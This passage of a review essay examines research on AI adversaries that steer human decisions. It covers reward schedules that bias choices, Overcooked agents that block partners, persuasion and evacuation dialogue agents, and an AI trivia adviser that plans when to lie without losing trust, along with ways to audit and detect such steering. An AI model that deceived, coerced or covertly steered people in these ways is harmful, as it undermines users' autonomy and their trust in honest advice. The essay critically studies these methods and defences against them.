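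A surrogate could in principle predict such changes if it were trained on records of the same people across many sessions, including their past encounters with adversaries. The 2020 data contain only single sessions under ordinary conditions. Designers can also make an adversary more cautious, for instance by penalizing actions unlike those in the data. This keeps the adversary close to the recorded behavior, but it doesn't help predict what people will learn next.

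### A fixed point that moves

George and colleagues use their four-unit networks to study how an adversary affects people's decision-making. Only two abstracts of the study appear to be public, both on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, and they leave out much that a reader would need to judge it.

The main measure Xiong and colleagues use is the *fixed point*, an internal state of the network that a given event no longer changes. When a network fitted to people's choices receives the same event over and over, such as "chose the first option, got nothing," its state usually changes less and less until it settles at a fixed point. Each combination of choice and reward has its own. Xiong and colleagues find these points numerically, by searching for states that one more update would leave almost unchanged. In a Q-learner, an option's value would approach 0 if the option were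 chosen endlessly without reward, and 1 if it were rewarded every time.

The fixed point for unrewarded choices of the first option moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 under the adversary. George and colleagues use logits as their unit, so these are presumably log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing that option. If so, after a long run of unrewarded choices of the first option, people choose it about 44% of the time under ordinary conditions and about 75% of the time under the adversary.

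A Q-learner in this task could not produce this result, because when one option's value is 0 and the other's is 0 or more, the softmax rule gives the first option at most a 50% chance of being chosen. The result does fit the adversary's use of partial reinforcement. Someone who has been rewarded for choosing the target only some of the time may well keep choosing it after an unrewarded choice.

In one abstract, George and colleagues write that adversaries "reshape the entire attractor landscape." But in the other, they report that in the two-option task, the fixed points after no reward moved significantly while those after a reward did not (p = 0.396).

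The shift may also partly reflect how often people chose the target. If these are the 2020 participants, the steered group chose it 70% of the time, or +0.85 in log-odds, while an unsteered group would choose it about half the time, or 0. A network can lower its loss by favoring the option chosen more often in its data, regardless of reward, so much of the move from −0.24 to +1.11 could be this choice bias in different units. The lack of movement after rewards counts somewhat against this explanation, since a general bias should appear there too. Researchers could settle the question by simulating identical Q-learners under ordinary and adversarial schedules, fitting small networks to both sets of choices, and comparing the fixed points. If the point moved as far as it did for people, the shift would not be evidence that people's way of learning had changed.

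Similar caution applies to the go/no-go results. The fixed point for the rare shape rose from −2.81 to +1.32. If these values are the log-odds of pressing the key, the probability of a press rose from 6% to 79%, whereas the actual share of mistaken presses in the 2020 experiment rose only from about 27% to 33%. The fixed point describes what would happen if the rare shape kept appearing forever, but nine in ten shapes in that task were common. It is therefore also an extrapolation, and the network has little data to support it.

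### Who resists

George and colleagues report that people's fixed points at baseline predicted their susceptibility to the adversary, with a correlation of −0.60. That would account for 36% of the variance in susceptibility. They also class 36% of people as resistant, but the match between the two figures is a coincidence. The resistant people were close to indifferent between the options at baseline.

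George and colleagues conclude that the threat is "individually predictable before it begins." Such a prediction requires a baseline for each person from before the steering. Neither abstract names the dataset, but the two tasks and the type of surrogate they replace match the 2020 study. In that study, the ordinary and adversarial data came from separate groups, so nobody in the steered groups had an ordinary session to serve as a baseline. George and colleagues may have used the early trials of each session, or their own data. Neither abstract mentions a prediction recorded in advance and then checked on new people.

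The correlation may be partly arithmetic. The slope in the abstracts, −0.86 logits per logit, suggests that susceptibility means the change in a person's fixed point, calculated as after minus before. Because "before" is subtracted, this change will tend to correlate negatively with "before". If people's later fixed points were unrelated to their earlier ones, the slope would be −1, and with equal spread in both the correlation would be about −0.7. The reported numbers are not far from that. On this reading, someone who started one logit higher than another person ended only 0.14 higher on average, so the baseline is a poor predictor of where people end up. Predicting the percentage of target choices would be more convincing, because that measure doesn't have the baseline built into it.

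People plausibly differ in susceptibility, whether or not this particular measure holds up. Xiong and colleagues found large differences in how steeply people's preferences rise with the size of a reward. An adversary that can only control the timing of rewards has little influence over someone whose slope is nearly flat. This may also be why near-indifferent people resisted. Someone who clicks at random resists steering only because rewards don't affect their choices.

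Other forms of influence also leave a lot of variation between people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared a neutral AI agent with two manipulative ones. Across the analyses of people's ratings, the type of agent accounted for between 5% and 16% of the variance.

### Looking for steering in the logs

George and colleagues also propose a way to audit companies that control rewards. An auditor would fit a small network to logs of users' behavior, compute each user's fixed point after unrewarded choices, and treat values outside the natural range as evidence of adversarial rewards. They call this the "first deployable auditing framework," but give no false-alarm rate in either abstract.

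The false-alarm rate matters a lot when few users are being steered. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 users are being steered, and the auditor flags any value more extreme than 95% of ordinary users' values. If the method catches all the steered users except the resistant 36%, it flags 64 steered users and 495 ordinary ones, so only about one flag in nine is correct. This calculation favors the method because it assumes the auditor can estimate each user's fixed point accurately. One session of the two-option task provides only 100 choices per person, which is very few for fitting a network to an individual.

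Averaging over thousands of users would remove most of that noise, and an auditor is usually more interested in the company than in any one user. But averaging can't distinguish steering from an ordinary improvement in one of the options. If one option starts to give a reward 35% of the time and the other 15%, people who have learned this will sensibly stay with the better one after a miss, and the fixed point may well rise as it does under an adversary. The "natural" range therefore has to include people who have experienced such changes. The public data from the Choice Engineering Competition would be a good starting point because they cover thousands of people under many schedules, but every schedule gave both options the same number of rewards, so the auditor would have to add some with unequal numbers.

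An auditor who could see the rewards that users missed would have a much simpler test. In the earlier worked example, the person found about 2.2 nontarget rewards instead of the 5 that random timing would give. That could easily be luck for one person, but 100 people would find about 220 rewards instead of about 500, and chance would rarely move the total by more than 40. A fixed schedule can also produce some of this pattern, because people drift toward the same option at the same time, so an auditor could tell from the count that rewards were hidden but not whether anyone intended it. The test also depends on records that a company might not keep or hand over.

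Auditors can study the suspected adversary's behavior instead of the user's. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models could recognize a malicious AI teammate from logs of its actions. Given ten rounds, the best two models, o3 and GPT-4.1, were right about 82% and 81% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Because single rounds produced false alarms, the paper suggests calling an agent malicious only after the number of suspicious rounds passes a threshold. This helps when false alarms are scattered, but less when an honest agent regularly does something that looks suspicious.

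### Warnings and practice

The human experiments provide very little evidence about whether people can notice steering or learn to resist it. Dezfouli and colleagues don't report warning any participants or asking them afterwards what they had noticed. According to *Behind RaCaS*, participants in the competition didn't know that researchers were competing to influence them. The biases of around 70% were therefore measured in people who had no particular reason to be suspicious.

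In the two-option task, a person who has been warned can defend perfectly against the adversary by flipping a coin on every trial. They will then choose the target half the time on average, whatever the adversary does. A person loses almost nothing by doing this, since the people who faced RaCaS won barely more than a coin-flipper would. In the trust task, the equivalent defense is to keep the money.

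Knowing when to use the defense is harder. Colleagues of RaCaS's designers saw a logic in fixed schedules, and people can presumably see manipulation in random rewards just as easily. An experiment on awareness would therefore need four groups: warned and unwarned people, each facing either the adversary or random rewards. If 60% of the people facing the adversary said afterwards that somebody had rigged the rewards, and 55% of those facing random rewards said the same, hardly anyone would have detected the steering. Comparing the warned and unwarned groups would show whether a warning lowers the bias or only makes people more suspicious.

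More practice could weaken or strengthen the bias. Longer sessions give people more chances to try the neglected option twice in a row and find what the adversary has hidden there, but they also give a habit more time to form. Bringing the same people back for several sessions, some with the same adversary and some with a refitted one, would show whether the bias falls with experience and whether refitting restores it.

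## Learning to influence a partner from recorded play

Surrogates cause trouble mostly because adversaries train against them, which leads the adversaries to situations where the surrogate is wrong. In 2023 Joey Hong, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, avoided this by training an agent only on recordings of pairs of people playing a cooking game. They then paired the agent with new people. The agent was meant to help, and it had a scoring rule that its partner didn't know about. It had to get the partner to act on the rule without being able to say anything.

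The game is Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen seen from above. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, move the cooked soup to a plate and deliver it for points. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* notes that a realistic stand-in for people is hard to build for a setting like this. The stand-in would have to run on its own choices for over a thousand steps, so small mistakes could add up.

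### Why unfamiliar actions are dangerous

*Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded interactions, with no new trials. Each recorded step contains the state s, the action a that the player took, the points r that followed, and the next state s′. In principle, deep Q-learning can run on these records as it did on simulated sessions, by moving the value of each recorded action toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

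The trouble comes from the "max", which ranges over every action available in the next state, including actions that nobody in the recordings took there. The network still estimates values for those actions, but no data constrain the estimates. Suppose all six actions in some state are really worth 10 points, and the network's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will then average about 12.5, and training passes that figure back through earlier steps. An ordinary learner would soon try the overrated action, get 10 points and correct the estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner can't do this, so it can end up preferring the actions it knows least about.

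Their remedy, which the Berkeley team used, adds a penalty to the usual error. In its most common form, the network minimizes the average over all recorded steps of

α [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)] + ½ [Q(s, a_rec) − (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))]²

where a_rec is the action that the recorded player took. The second term is ordinary Q-learning. The first is the penalty, and α sets its weight (it has nothing to do with the learning rate in the simple Q-learner).

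The penalty lowers the values of all actions, the highest ones most, and raises the value of the recorded action. For example, in a state with two actions, the recorded one might have a value of 5 and the other, which nobody tried, a value of 7. The penalty is then log(e⁵ + e⁷) − 5, or about 2.13, and the network can reduce it by lowering the 7 or raising the 5. If the untried action had a value of 1, the penalty would be only 0.02. So the penalty mostly affects untried actions that the network values more highly than what people did.

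The expression in the first pair of brackets is also the negative logarithm of the probability that a softmax rule with β = 1 would give to the recorded action. Researchers minimize the same quantity when they fit a surrogate to the person the agent will influence, but here it applies to the player the agent will replace. With a very large α, the agent imitates that player, while with α at zero, it uses the network's value estimates even where the recorded play doesn't support them.

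Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the learned values will, with high probability, understate how well the policy does. Low estimates can also cause mistakes, since an agent may pass up a good action because too few people tried it. Research on this excess pessimism continues, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces it with a method that learns from several recorded steps at a time.

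### Joining two recordings

An agent this cautious can still find a way of influencing people that nobody in the recordings used. Suppose the team earns 40 points when the human partner delivers a soup. In one recorded game, a player puts a plate on a counter near the pot, but the partner ignores it and the team earns nothing from it. In another, a plate is already lying near the partner, who picks it up, fills it and delivers the soup ten steps later.

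With the researchers' discount of γ = 0.99, the network learns from the second game that having a plate near the partner is worth about 40 × 0.99¹⁰, or 36 points. Q-learning values an action by the situation it leads to. Putting the plate down in the first game led to a similar situation, so that action is now worth nearly 36 points too, even though that game ended without a delivery. If half the recorded partners ignored the plate, as the partner in the first game did, and the rest delivered a soup, the value would settle at around 18, which may still be higher than the value of carrying the plate to the pot alone.

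The penalty doesn't prevent this because it applies to single actions. Somebody in the recorded play put a plate down in roughly the same situation, so the action is familiar and only the sequence is new. The situations don't have to match exactly, because the network receives 64 numbers describing the kitchen, such as the agent's position relative to its partner, the nearest plate and the pot, and it treats similar situations alike.

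But the agent has to assume that the first partner could have behaved like the second. Perhaps the person who grabbed the stray plate was an experienced player and the person who ignored it was a beginner. The 64 numbers describe only the kitchen, so the agent can't tell the two partners apart, and it may leave plates for people who will never use them.

### Scoring old games by new rules

For each of two kitchen layouts, the researchers recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps under the ordinary rules. They added five games in which one player secretly earned a small bonus for moving ingredients to counters. They then changed the scoring to count soups double if the human partner delivered them in the first layout, or if they contained only tomatoes in the second.

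Without replaying the old games, the researchers replaced the points recorded at each step with the points the new rule would have given. A soup that the partner had delivered now counted double, and the secret bonus was removed. This works whenever the records contain enough information to apply the new rule, so the same games can be used to train for many goals. But the games must include the kinds of actions the goal requires. If nobody had ever picked up a tomato, the agent would have learned nothing from doubling the value of tomato soup.

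The researchers correctly stress that none of these games contained an example of successful influence, but they had deliberately added variety to the records. People playing Overcooked often pass each other ingredients over the counters, but they usually play sensibly and make few pointless moves. The five bonus games supplied some, because one player had a reason to put ingredients on counters even when it didn't help the team. The researchers argue that records from more complicated activities would contain this variety anyway. They may be right, but confirming it would require a test on records that nobody had arranged.

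An agent can score well after relabeling for reasons other than the new labels. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data* that offline methods perform well on many standard datasets even when every reward is set to zero or has its sign reversed. It seems less likely that the Overcooked result arose without help from the new labels. With zero rewards, the agent would learn almost entirely from the penalty, which pulls it toward imitation, and the plain imitators that the Berkeley team tested did much worse.

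### Ten people in the kitchen

Ten people played with the trained agents, in 30 games of 400 steps for each layout and method. The players didn't know about the doubled points. The researchers compared agents trained by offline reinforcement learning with agents that imitated either all the recorded games or only the ten highest-scoring ones. Science News also describes a comparison with agents trained without the human data, by playing with each other.

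In the game that rewarded delivery by the human, the offline agent and its partners averaged 220 points, about 50% more than the best alternative. In the tomato game they averaged 165, about double. The offline agent also did better under the ordinary rules, by a smaller margin. The imitators were unlikely to score well in the modified games, because the people they copied hadn't been playing for those points.

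These differences are large, but the sample is small, and points measure influence only indirectly. Suppose the human delivers none of the soups with a rival agent and half of them with the offline agent. The score rises by 50% with no increase in the number of soups. But it would also rise by 50% if the offline agent cooked faster and the human behaved as before.

The researchers raised this question and answered it with an example. In one game, the agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner, who was carrying an onion, dropped it, picked up the plate and served the soup. According to Science News, the team found no case in the human games of one player passing a plate to the other like this. The example of the tactic is convincing, but it doesn't show how often the tactic worked. Stefanos Nikolaidis, a roboticist at the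 University of Southern California who took no part in the research, told Science News that he wished the researchers had documented more fully how the method changed people's behavior. Reporting the share of soups that people delivered with each agent would have provided most of that documentation.

### Reading the partner's strategy

A plate on the counter is useful whatever the partner is planning, but whether blocking helps depends on the partner's plan. When only tomato soup earns double the reward, standing in front of the onions can help if the partner is heading for them, but wastes time if the partner is already heading for the tomatoes. The agent therefore has to respond to the partner's *latent strategy*, the unobserved plan or habit that governs what the partner does next.

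The researchers' second method estimates this strategy from recent play. An encoder network turns the last four states into eight numbers, called z, and a decoder network uses z to predict which of the six actions the partner will take next. The two networks train together without strategy labels, so z comes to hold whatever helps to predict the partner. Another term in the training objective penalizes abrupt changes in z from one step to the next. The agent then learns values Q(s, a, z) by the conservative method, so the same action in the same kitchen can have a higher value against one strategy than against another.

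Blocking takes time and earns the agent no immediate points. It earns points only through the tomato soups that the partner later helps make, and the values include those points. The idea is close to opponent shaping, but the agent learns the effects of its actions from recorded play rather than by playing against learners.

The team recorded 20 new games in each of two more open layouts, where players could get in each other's way. This time one player knew about the tomato bonus, and the other knew only that they were missing some information. The recordings therefore contained examples of influence, and the agent had to learn when to use it. The same ten people then tested the agents. Two agents that took the partner's past behavior into account did far better than those that looked only at the current state, and the one with a separately trained z did best. Science News reports a gain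 of roughly 50% from inferring strategy. The second-best agent received the same history but had no separate network for interpreting it, so the best agent's advantage over it came from how the training was organized, not from extra information.

In the researchers' example, the agent blocks the way to the onions until the partner turns toward the tomatoes, then goes back to its own work. Science News reports that the agent learned to block repeatedly until people left the onions alone. Micah Carroll, another Berkeley researcher, told the magazine that one could see this as a form of coercion.

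The blocking may have changed people's plans or only their route, since anyone will walk around an obstacle while it is there. If it changed their plans, they would keep choosing tomatoes after the way to the onions was clear, and the time until they went back to onions would measure the change. The agent estimates its partner's strategy from only four states of a 400-step game, which is enough to work out where someone is heading but very little for learning how they generally play.

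Even so, this was a step beyond earlier work, which had trained against scripted partners. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) taught a robot arm to block air hockey shots from a second robot, which followed a rule of never aiming where the first had just blocked. The blocker earned a bonus for stops on the left. It learned to predict the next shot from the previous round and stopped 91% of the last 100 shots, while an agent that ignored the striker's strategy stopped 44%. The blocker also drew 41% of the shots to the left, compared with the 33% expected from an even split among left, middle and right. The maximum possible was 50%, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

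In Xie and colleagues' work, the opponent's strategy changed only between rounds. The Overcooked agent updates its estimate at every step, so it can react when a person changes their mind mid-task. The hockey robot also trained against a scripted opponent that shot cleanly, and it learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed against people's less precise shots. Xie and colleagues found the policy that influenced its opponent too brittle for humans, so they tested only a version that did not try to influence its opponent. That version blocked 29 of 40 shots from one expert player, while the agent that ignored the opponent's strategy blocked 18.

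Later research has used latent strategies in other ways. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an Overcooked agent that identifies its teammate's type and responds accordingly, and the study tested it with people it had not played with before. The agent is meant more to adapt to a partner than to influence one. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) examines how long influence lasts. In its simulated driving task, a robot using the latent-strategy approach had more collisions than one using the proposed alternative because it couldn't keep the simulated driver out of its lane. Researchers also still use explicit models of people. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) lists offline learning as one of several approaches, and its own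 robots plan a few steps ahead and keep revising the plan.

### From kitchens to conversations

Offline learning from conversation has so far produced weak results with people, although conversation seems well suited to it because so many records exist.

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, trained an agent to ask for donations to the charity Save the Children. They started from 1,017 conversations in which one person had tried to persuade another to donate up to $2. According to *Refine and Imitate* (2020), which used the same dataset, 54% of the listeners gave something and the average gift was $0.35. Records like these contain few examples of good persuasion for an agent to combine. So one language model read each finished conversation and suggested what the persuader could have said instead, and a second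 model wrote out how the conversation might have continued. The agent then learned offline from both the real and the invented conversations.

The second model serves as a surrogate, though it isn't called one, because it generates the listener's replies. The team noticed that standard language models simulated listeners who were too agreeable, so they trained the model on the real conversations. They also trained another version on the quarter of those conversations with the smallest gifts, to simulate listeners who were harder to persuade.

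Fifteen people then talked to the agents and could keep whatever they didn't donate. They gave the trained agent $0.57 on average, compared with $0.51 for the best agent that didn't use offline reinforcement learning. This six-cent gap can't support the abstract's claim that the method "greatly outperforms" existing agents in this study. Individual gifts to the trained agent had a standard deviation of $0.75, so even if all 15 people had talked to it three times, the margin of error on its average alone would be about 22 cents.

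In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) moved to a larger model, GPT-4. They left it unchanged and trained a small network to estimate the likelihood of various outcomes if GPT-4 followed a given plan. GPT-4 received these estimates in words, for instance that the donor would probably remain unconvinced, and revised its plan. Average donations rose from $0.54 to $0.87. When the network supplied only a single number for the chance of success, donations averaged $0.53. GPT-3.5 simulated all the donors, including those in the training conversations, so the experiment does not show whether the method would influence people.

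In the most recent test on people, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, trained a system to persuade reluctant residents to evacuate during wildfires. A language model writes the messages, and a network trained offline picks a style of persuasion for each turn based on what the resident has said. To deal with unfamiliar actions, they used implicit Q-learning, which avoids the dangerous "max" by estimating a situation's value from recorded actions only, giving more weight to those that turned out well.

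People playing the residents agreed to leave in 79% of cases with the trained model, compared with 74% for the same language model with no training data and 68% for one that looked up examples from past conversations. Each figure is an average of the rates for individual residents, some of whom appeared in only two conversations per method. If every conversation counts equally, the totals are 44, 42 and 35 out of 54, so the trained model succeeded in two more conversations than the untrained one.

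| Task | Partners | Trained offline | Best agent without offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, 2024 | 15 people | $0.57 | $0.51 |
| Donations, 2024 | Simulated | $0.85 | $0.51 |
| Donations, 2025 | Simulated | $0.87 | $0.78 |
| Evacuation, 2026 | People playing residents | 79% | 74% |
| Evacuation, 2026 | Simulated | 63% | 81% |

The 2024 donation agent looked much better in tests with simulated partners than in tests with people, while the evacuation system looked worse in simulation than an untrained one. One possible reason is that the donation agent had learned partly from replies written by a language model and was then tested on donors played by one. The team's explanation is that half the simulated donors were hostile or skeptical, and that its agent does best with such people. The evacuation system hadn't trained on its simulated residents, so it couldn't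 have learned their quirks. If Zhang and colleagues had used simulation to choose among their three systems, they would have rejected the one that did slightly better than the others with people.

Another weakness of the evacuation recordings is that each style was used with only one resident, and more conversations of the same kind wouldn't fix this. The data don't show how that resident would have responded to a different style, so the network has to estimate it from residents who sound similar. A style could also get a high value just because its resident was easy to persuade.

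Persuasion may not need this sort of training. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), simply instructing five leading language models to promote certain books shifted people's choices far more than listing those books first. Over half the shoppers picked a promoted book even after a warning that the chatbot would favor some products. Trained methods have yet to clearly beat this simple one, just as they have yet to clearly beat RaCaS in the two-option task.

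### Recordings compared with a surrogate

The Overcooked agent used 24,000 steps of ordinary play per layout in its first experiment, plus the five bonus games. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their surrogate for the two-option task to 48,400 choices. The tasks are too different for comparing the totals to mean much, and the content of the records matters more. An adversary with a surrogate can try any sequence of rewards and get a predicted response, though the prediction may be wrong, while an offline agent can use only moves that somebody made in roughly the same situation. The offline agent therefore needs records in which the influencing player's moves vary a lot. For example, a company whose app has always sent the same reminder at the same hour couldn't learn a better one from its logs.

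The second Overcooked method also uses something close to a surrogate, because its encoder and decoder are a fitted model of the partner. In that model, z serves the same purpose as the hidden state that Dezfouli and colleagues tracked for each live participant. But the agent never trains against the model, so it can't exploit the model's mistakes as an adversary does, though it can still misjudge a partner.

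Dezfouli and colleagues could test their candidate adversaries in simulated sessions and pick the best. A team working offline has no simulator, so it must either choose α and decide when to stop training using only the network's own estimates, or try the candidates on people.

The lack of a simulated partner also makes an offline agent harder to inspect. Someone who has both an adversary and its surrogate can run them together thousands of times and see which tactics emerge, as Dezfouli and colleagues did. With an offline agent, an inspector can check what it would do in any recorded situation but can't see what would happen next. The recordings can still help explain the agent's choices. If it puts a high value on dropping plates, an inspector can look for the games in which partners picked plates up and judge whether those partners resemble the people the agent will meet. The 2025 donation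 system allows more inspection because it estimates outcomes that a person can read.

Both methods can fail when people change their behavior. Every partner in the Overcooked recordings was responding to another human, and may have assumed that a blocked path was due to clumsiness. Someone who blames a machine for blocking them might resist, or learn to fake a move toward the tomatoes so that the agent goes away. No one in the recordings did this, so a surrogate fitted to that data wouldn't do it either.

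A direct comparison would be easy to run on the two-option task, because the 484 recorded sessions already contain the rewards each schedule assigned and the choices people made. A researcher could score every choice of the target as one point, train an offline agent to act as the schedule, and use each session twice by swapping the names of the squares. Randomly assigning new participants to this agent, to Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary or to RaCaS would show whether the benefit of training on a surrogate outweighs the harm from the surrogate's errors.

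## Advisers trained to mislead

An adviser can influence people only by giving them information, not by rewarding them for choosing the left square or standing between them and the onions. The information has no effect unless people believe it, and people who hear from the same adviser repeatedly learn how far to trust it. An adversarial adviser therefore has to ration its lies, much as the two-option adversary rations its rewards.

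Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, tested such an adversary on 25 teams of three university students. Each team played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In every round, the players answer a question separately, see the assistant's answer and discuss it. Each player then divides a fixed number of points among the three players and the assistant, and the team scores the points placed on members who answered correctly:

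Score = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of player i's points that goes to member j, and pⱼ is 1 if that member was right and 0 if not. A player who puts 40 of 100 points on the assistant loses all 40 if it is wrong. At the end of the round everyone learns the correct answer.

For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the other 15, it tried to lower the team's score without the players' knowledge. Judging by the paper's breakdown of accuracy by difficulty, the players were right only about 42% of the time in the early rounds, so it made sense for them to trust the assistant.

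### The price of a lie

A wrong answer from the adviser loses the team points if the players believe it, but it also makes them less likely to believe the adviser's next answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, describe this as a limit on any attack that works through an AI adviser, because the adviser can't mislead people who have stopped relying on it. In their simulations, attacking more often did not always do more damage. They also searched a list of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI models and found only nine that dealt seriously with the people using the models.

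To time its lies well, the assistant needs to predict how much trust each one will cost. Musaffar and colleagues gave it two alternative models of trust. The *cognitive model*, adapted from earlier research on one person working with one machine, treats a player's trust in a teammate as a random draw from a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1:

t ~ Beta(1 + w_s n_s, 1 + w_f n_f)

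The player has seen the teammate succeed n_s times and fail n_f times, and the weights w_s and w_f set how strongly each success and failure counts. The player's average trust in the teammate is (1 + w_s n_s) / (2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f). The model predicts how each player will split the points by scaling that player's trust in the four members so that the four values add up to one.

Suppose both weights are 1, the assistant has been right in eight rounds out of ten, and each human has been right in four. Average trust is 9/12 = 0.75 for the assistant and 5/12 = 0.42 for each human, so the assistant gets 37.5% of the points. If it lies now, each player earns 37.5 fewer points than if it tells the truth. Its share in the next round will be 35.6% after a lie, compared with 38.1% after the truth. Even if it lies in all 14 remaining rounds, that gap of about 2.5 points a round adds up to only about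 34 points, which is less than 37.5, so the assistant should lie immediately.

If a failure instead counts three times as much as a success, the lie gains 47 points but could lose about 75 later, so the assistant may do better to wait. Both calculations keep the humans' records fixed. A model that underestimates how strongly people react to mistakes will make the assistant lie too early and too often.

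The alternative was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 16 units. It took the round number, who was right in the current round and how often each player had been right over the last five, and predicted the split of points for all three players. Since it makes no difference which student is called player 1, the researchers turned each training example into six by reordering the players.

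When Musaffar and colleagues held out one team at a time, the network predicted the splits best. The cognitive model predicted them worse than assuming that everyone gets an equal share, though it predicted scores slightly better than that assumption did. The abstract of the later conference version of *Learning to Lie* describes the cognitive model more favorably, saying that it "does not lag too far behind."

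The team used a planning program as the adversary, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues had trained a second network. In each round the program used one of the trust models to predict the results of lying and of telling the truth, including the effects on later rounds, and picked whichever would do more total damage. It planned to the end of the game with the cognitive model but only five rounds ahead with the network model, because longer plans took too much computation.

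Some of the assistant's behavior came from hand-written rules. It told the truth when all three players were right and gave a wrong answer when all three were wrong. When it lied, it copied the answer of the most accurate player so far, if that player was wrong in that round, which made the lie look like a reasonable mistake. The trust model therefore mattered only when some players were right and others were wrong. If each player was right about 43% of the time, independently of the others, this would happen in about 11 of the 15 rounds.

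### What happened to the teams

The 13 teams that faced the network-based attacker scored significantly lower in the last 15 rounds than in the first ten (p < 0.01). Scores also fell for the 12 teams that faced the cognitive-model attacker, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The network-based attacker did significantly more damage than the other (p < 0.05).

With only 12 teams, a p-value of 0.12 is poor evidence that the cognitive attacker was harmless. The direct comparison is more informative, but the attackers differed in more than their models of trust. They also planned different distances ahead and had different goals. The network-based attacker tried to minimize the team's score, while the cognitive attacker tried to maximize how far the team's expected score with the assistant fell below its expected score without it. The researchers also added a penalty to the cognitive attacker's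 goal, based on the assistant's ratio of right to wrong answers, to compensate for the cognitive model's weaknesses. The network-based attacker's better results may have come from its better model, its simpler goal or both.

Comparing each team with its own earlier rounds cancels out differences in skill between teams. Harder questions don't seem to explain the drop either, because teams chose the hardest level 47% of the time before the attack and 49% during it, and their own accuracy rose slightly.

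The larger problem is that the teams lost a good adviser when the attack began. Suppose players put 37.5% of their points on an assistant that is right 75% of the time and the rest on humans who are right 42% of the time. Each player then earns about 54 points a round. If the assistant left and its points went to the humans, each player would earn 42. Some of the measured damage would therefore have occurred without deception. The experiment needed a comparison group whose assistant lied at random, or in every round from the eleventh on, to show how much the planning contributed. The difference between the two attackers suggests the planning contributed something.

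The players reacted to the network-based attacker by putting steadily fewer points on the assistant's answers (p < 0.001 for the trend), but they didn't learn to favor their best teammate or discount their worst. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have damaged the best player's reputation by agreeing with that player's mistakes. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the players' abilities were too similar to tell apart.

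### Language models in the players' seats

The researchers then had four language models divide the points in place of the players. The assistant's decisions depended on who had been right, not on where the points went, so the researchers could replay the human games. They gave each model the members' records, their answers and the chat log, but withheld the questions because the models could probably answer them.

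Over the whole game, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini scored slightly below the human teams and DeepSeek-R1 slightly above. All four did significantly worse during the attack, even though they had been warned that teammates might be malicious and told to identify any who were. The two that reason step by step before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most, partly because they had been doing best before the attack. Losing a helpful assistant would also have lowered the models' scores. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may be harder to fool.

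The recordings used in *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* come from these games. Without extra training, the language models in that study judged every round harmless when they saw only one round at a time. After fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on 50 single rounds, the researchers got the best results by raising the alarm at the third suspicious round. That rule was correct about 78% of the time, but at least a fifth of the attack is over by the time the alarm is raised.

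### Trust without feedback

Players in the trivia game could learn to distrust the assistant because they saw the right answer after every round. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without that feedback. Their participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for either right or wrong answers. With feedback, people came to accept the advice of an always-right model 67% of the time and that of an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which advice to trust.

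Even feedback gave people limited protection on questions they were unsure about. In one experiment, after the model had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, 61% of participants still accepted its answer to a question on which they had felt little confidence. Participants also couldn't tell whether the model was making honest mistakes or deliberately deceiving them, and rated the two almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale).

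This evidence suggests that an adviser loses little trust by lying when people never find out the right answer, as with much medical or career advice. An adversary in that setting would have less need for a model to choose when to lie. But such a model would also be harder to build, because both of Musaffar and colleagues' models take as input whether each answer was right.

People who are confident in their own judgment can supply some of the feedback themselves. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which an attacker tried to make people stop trusting a good adviser. In it, 225 people identified birds in photographs with help from an AI model that was 96% accurate. The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs so that the model misidentified them. On the next ten, which were unaltered, people followed the model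 less if its earlier mistakes had been on birds that most people found easy than if the mistakes had been placed at random (p = 0.031). The timing of the mistakes accounted for only about 2% of the variation between people. The researchers also fitted a model of hidden trust to the data and used it to plan attacks, but they tested those attacks only on simulated people.

An adviser can also benefit from distrust. *ToP-ToM* (2023) reports that a simulated robot trained to maximize team performance without regard for trust began to use reverse psychology on its simulated partner. To prevent this, the paper proposes including the partner's trust in the robot's reward.

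### Changing the explanation and leaving the advice alone

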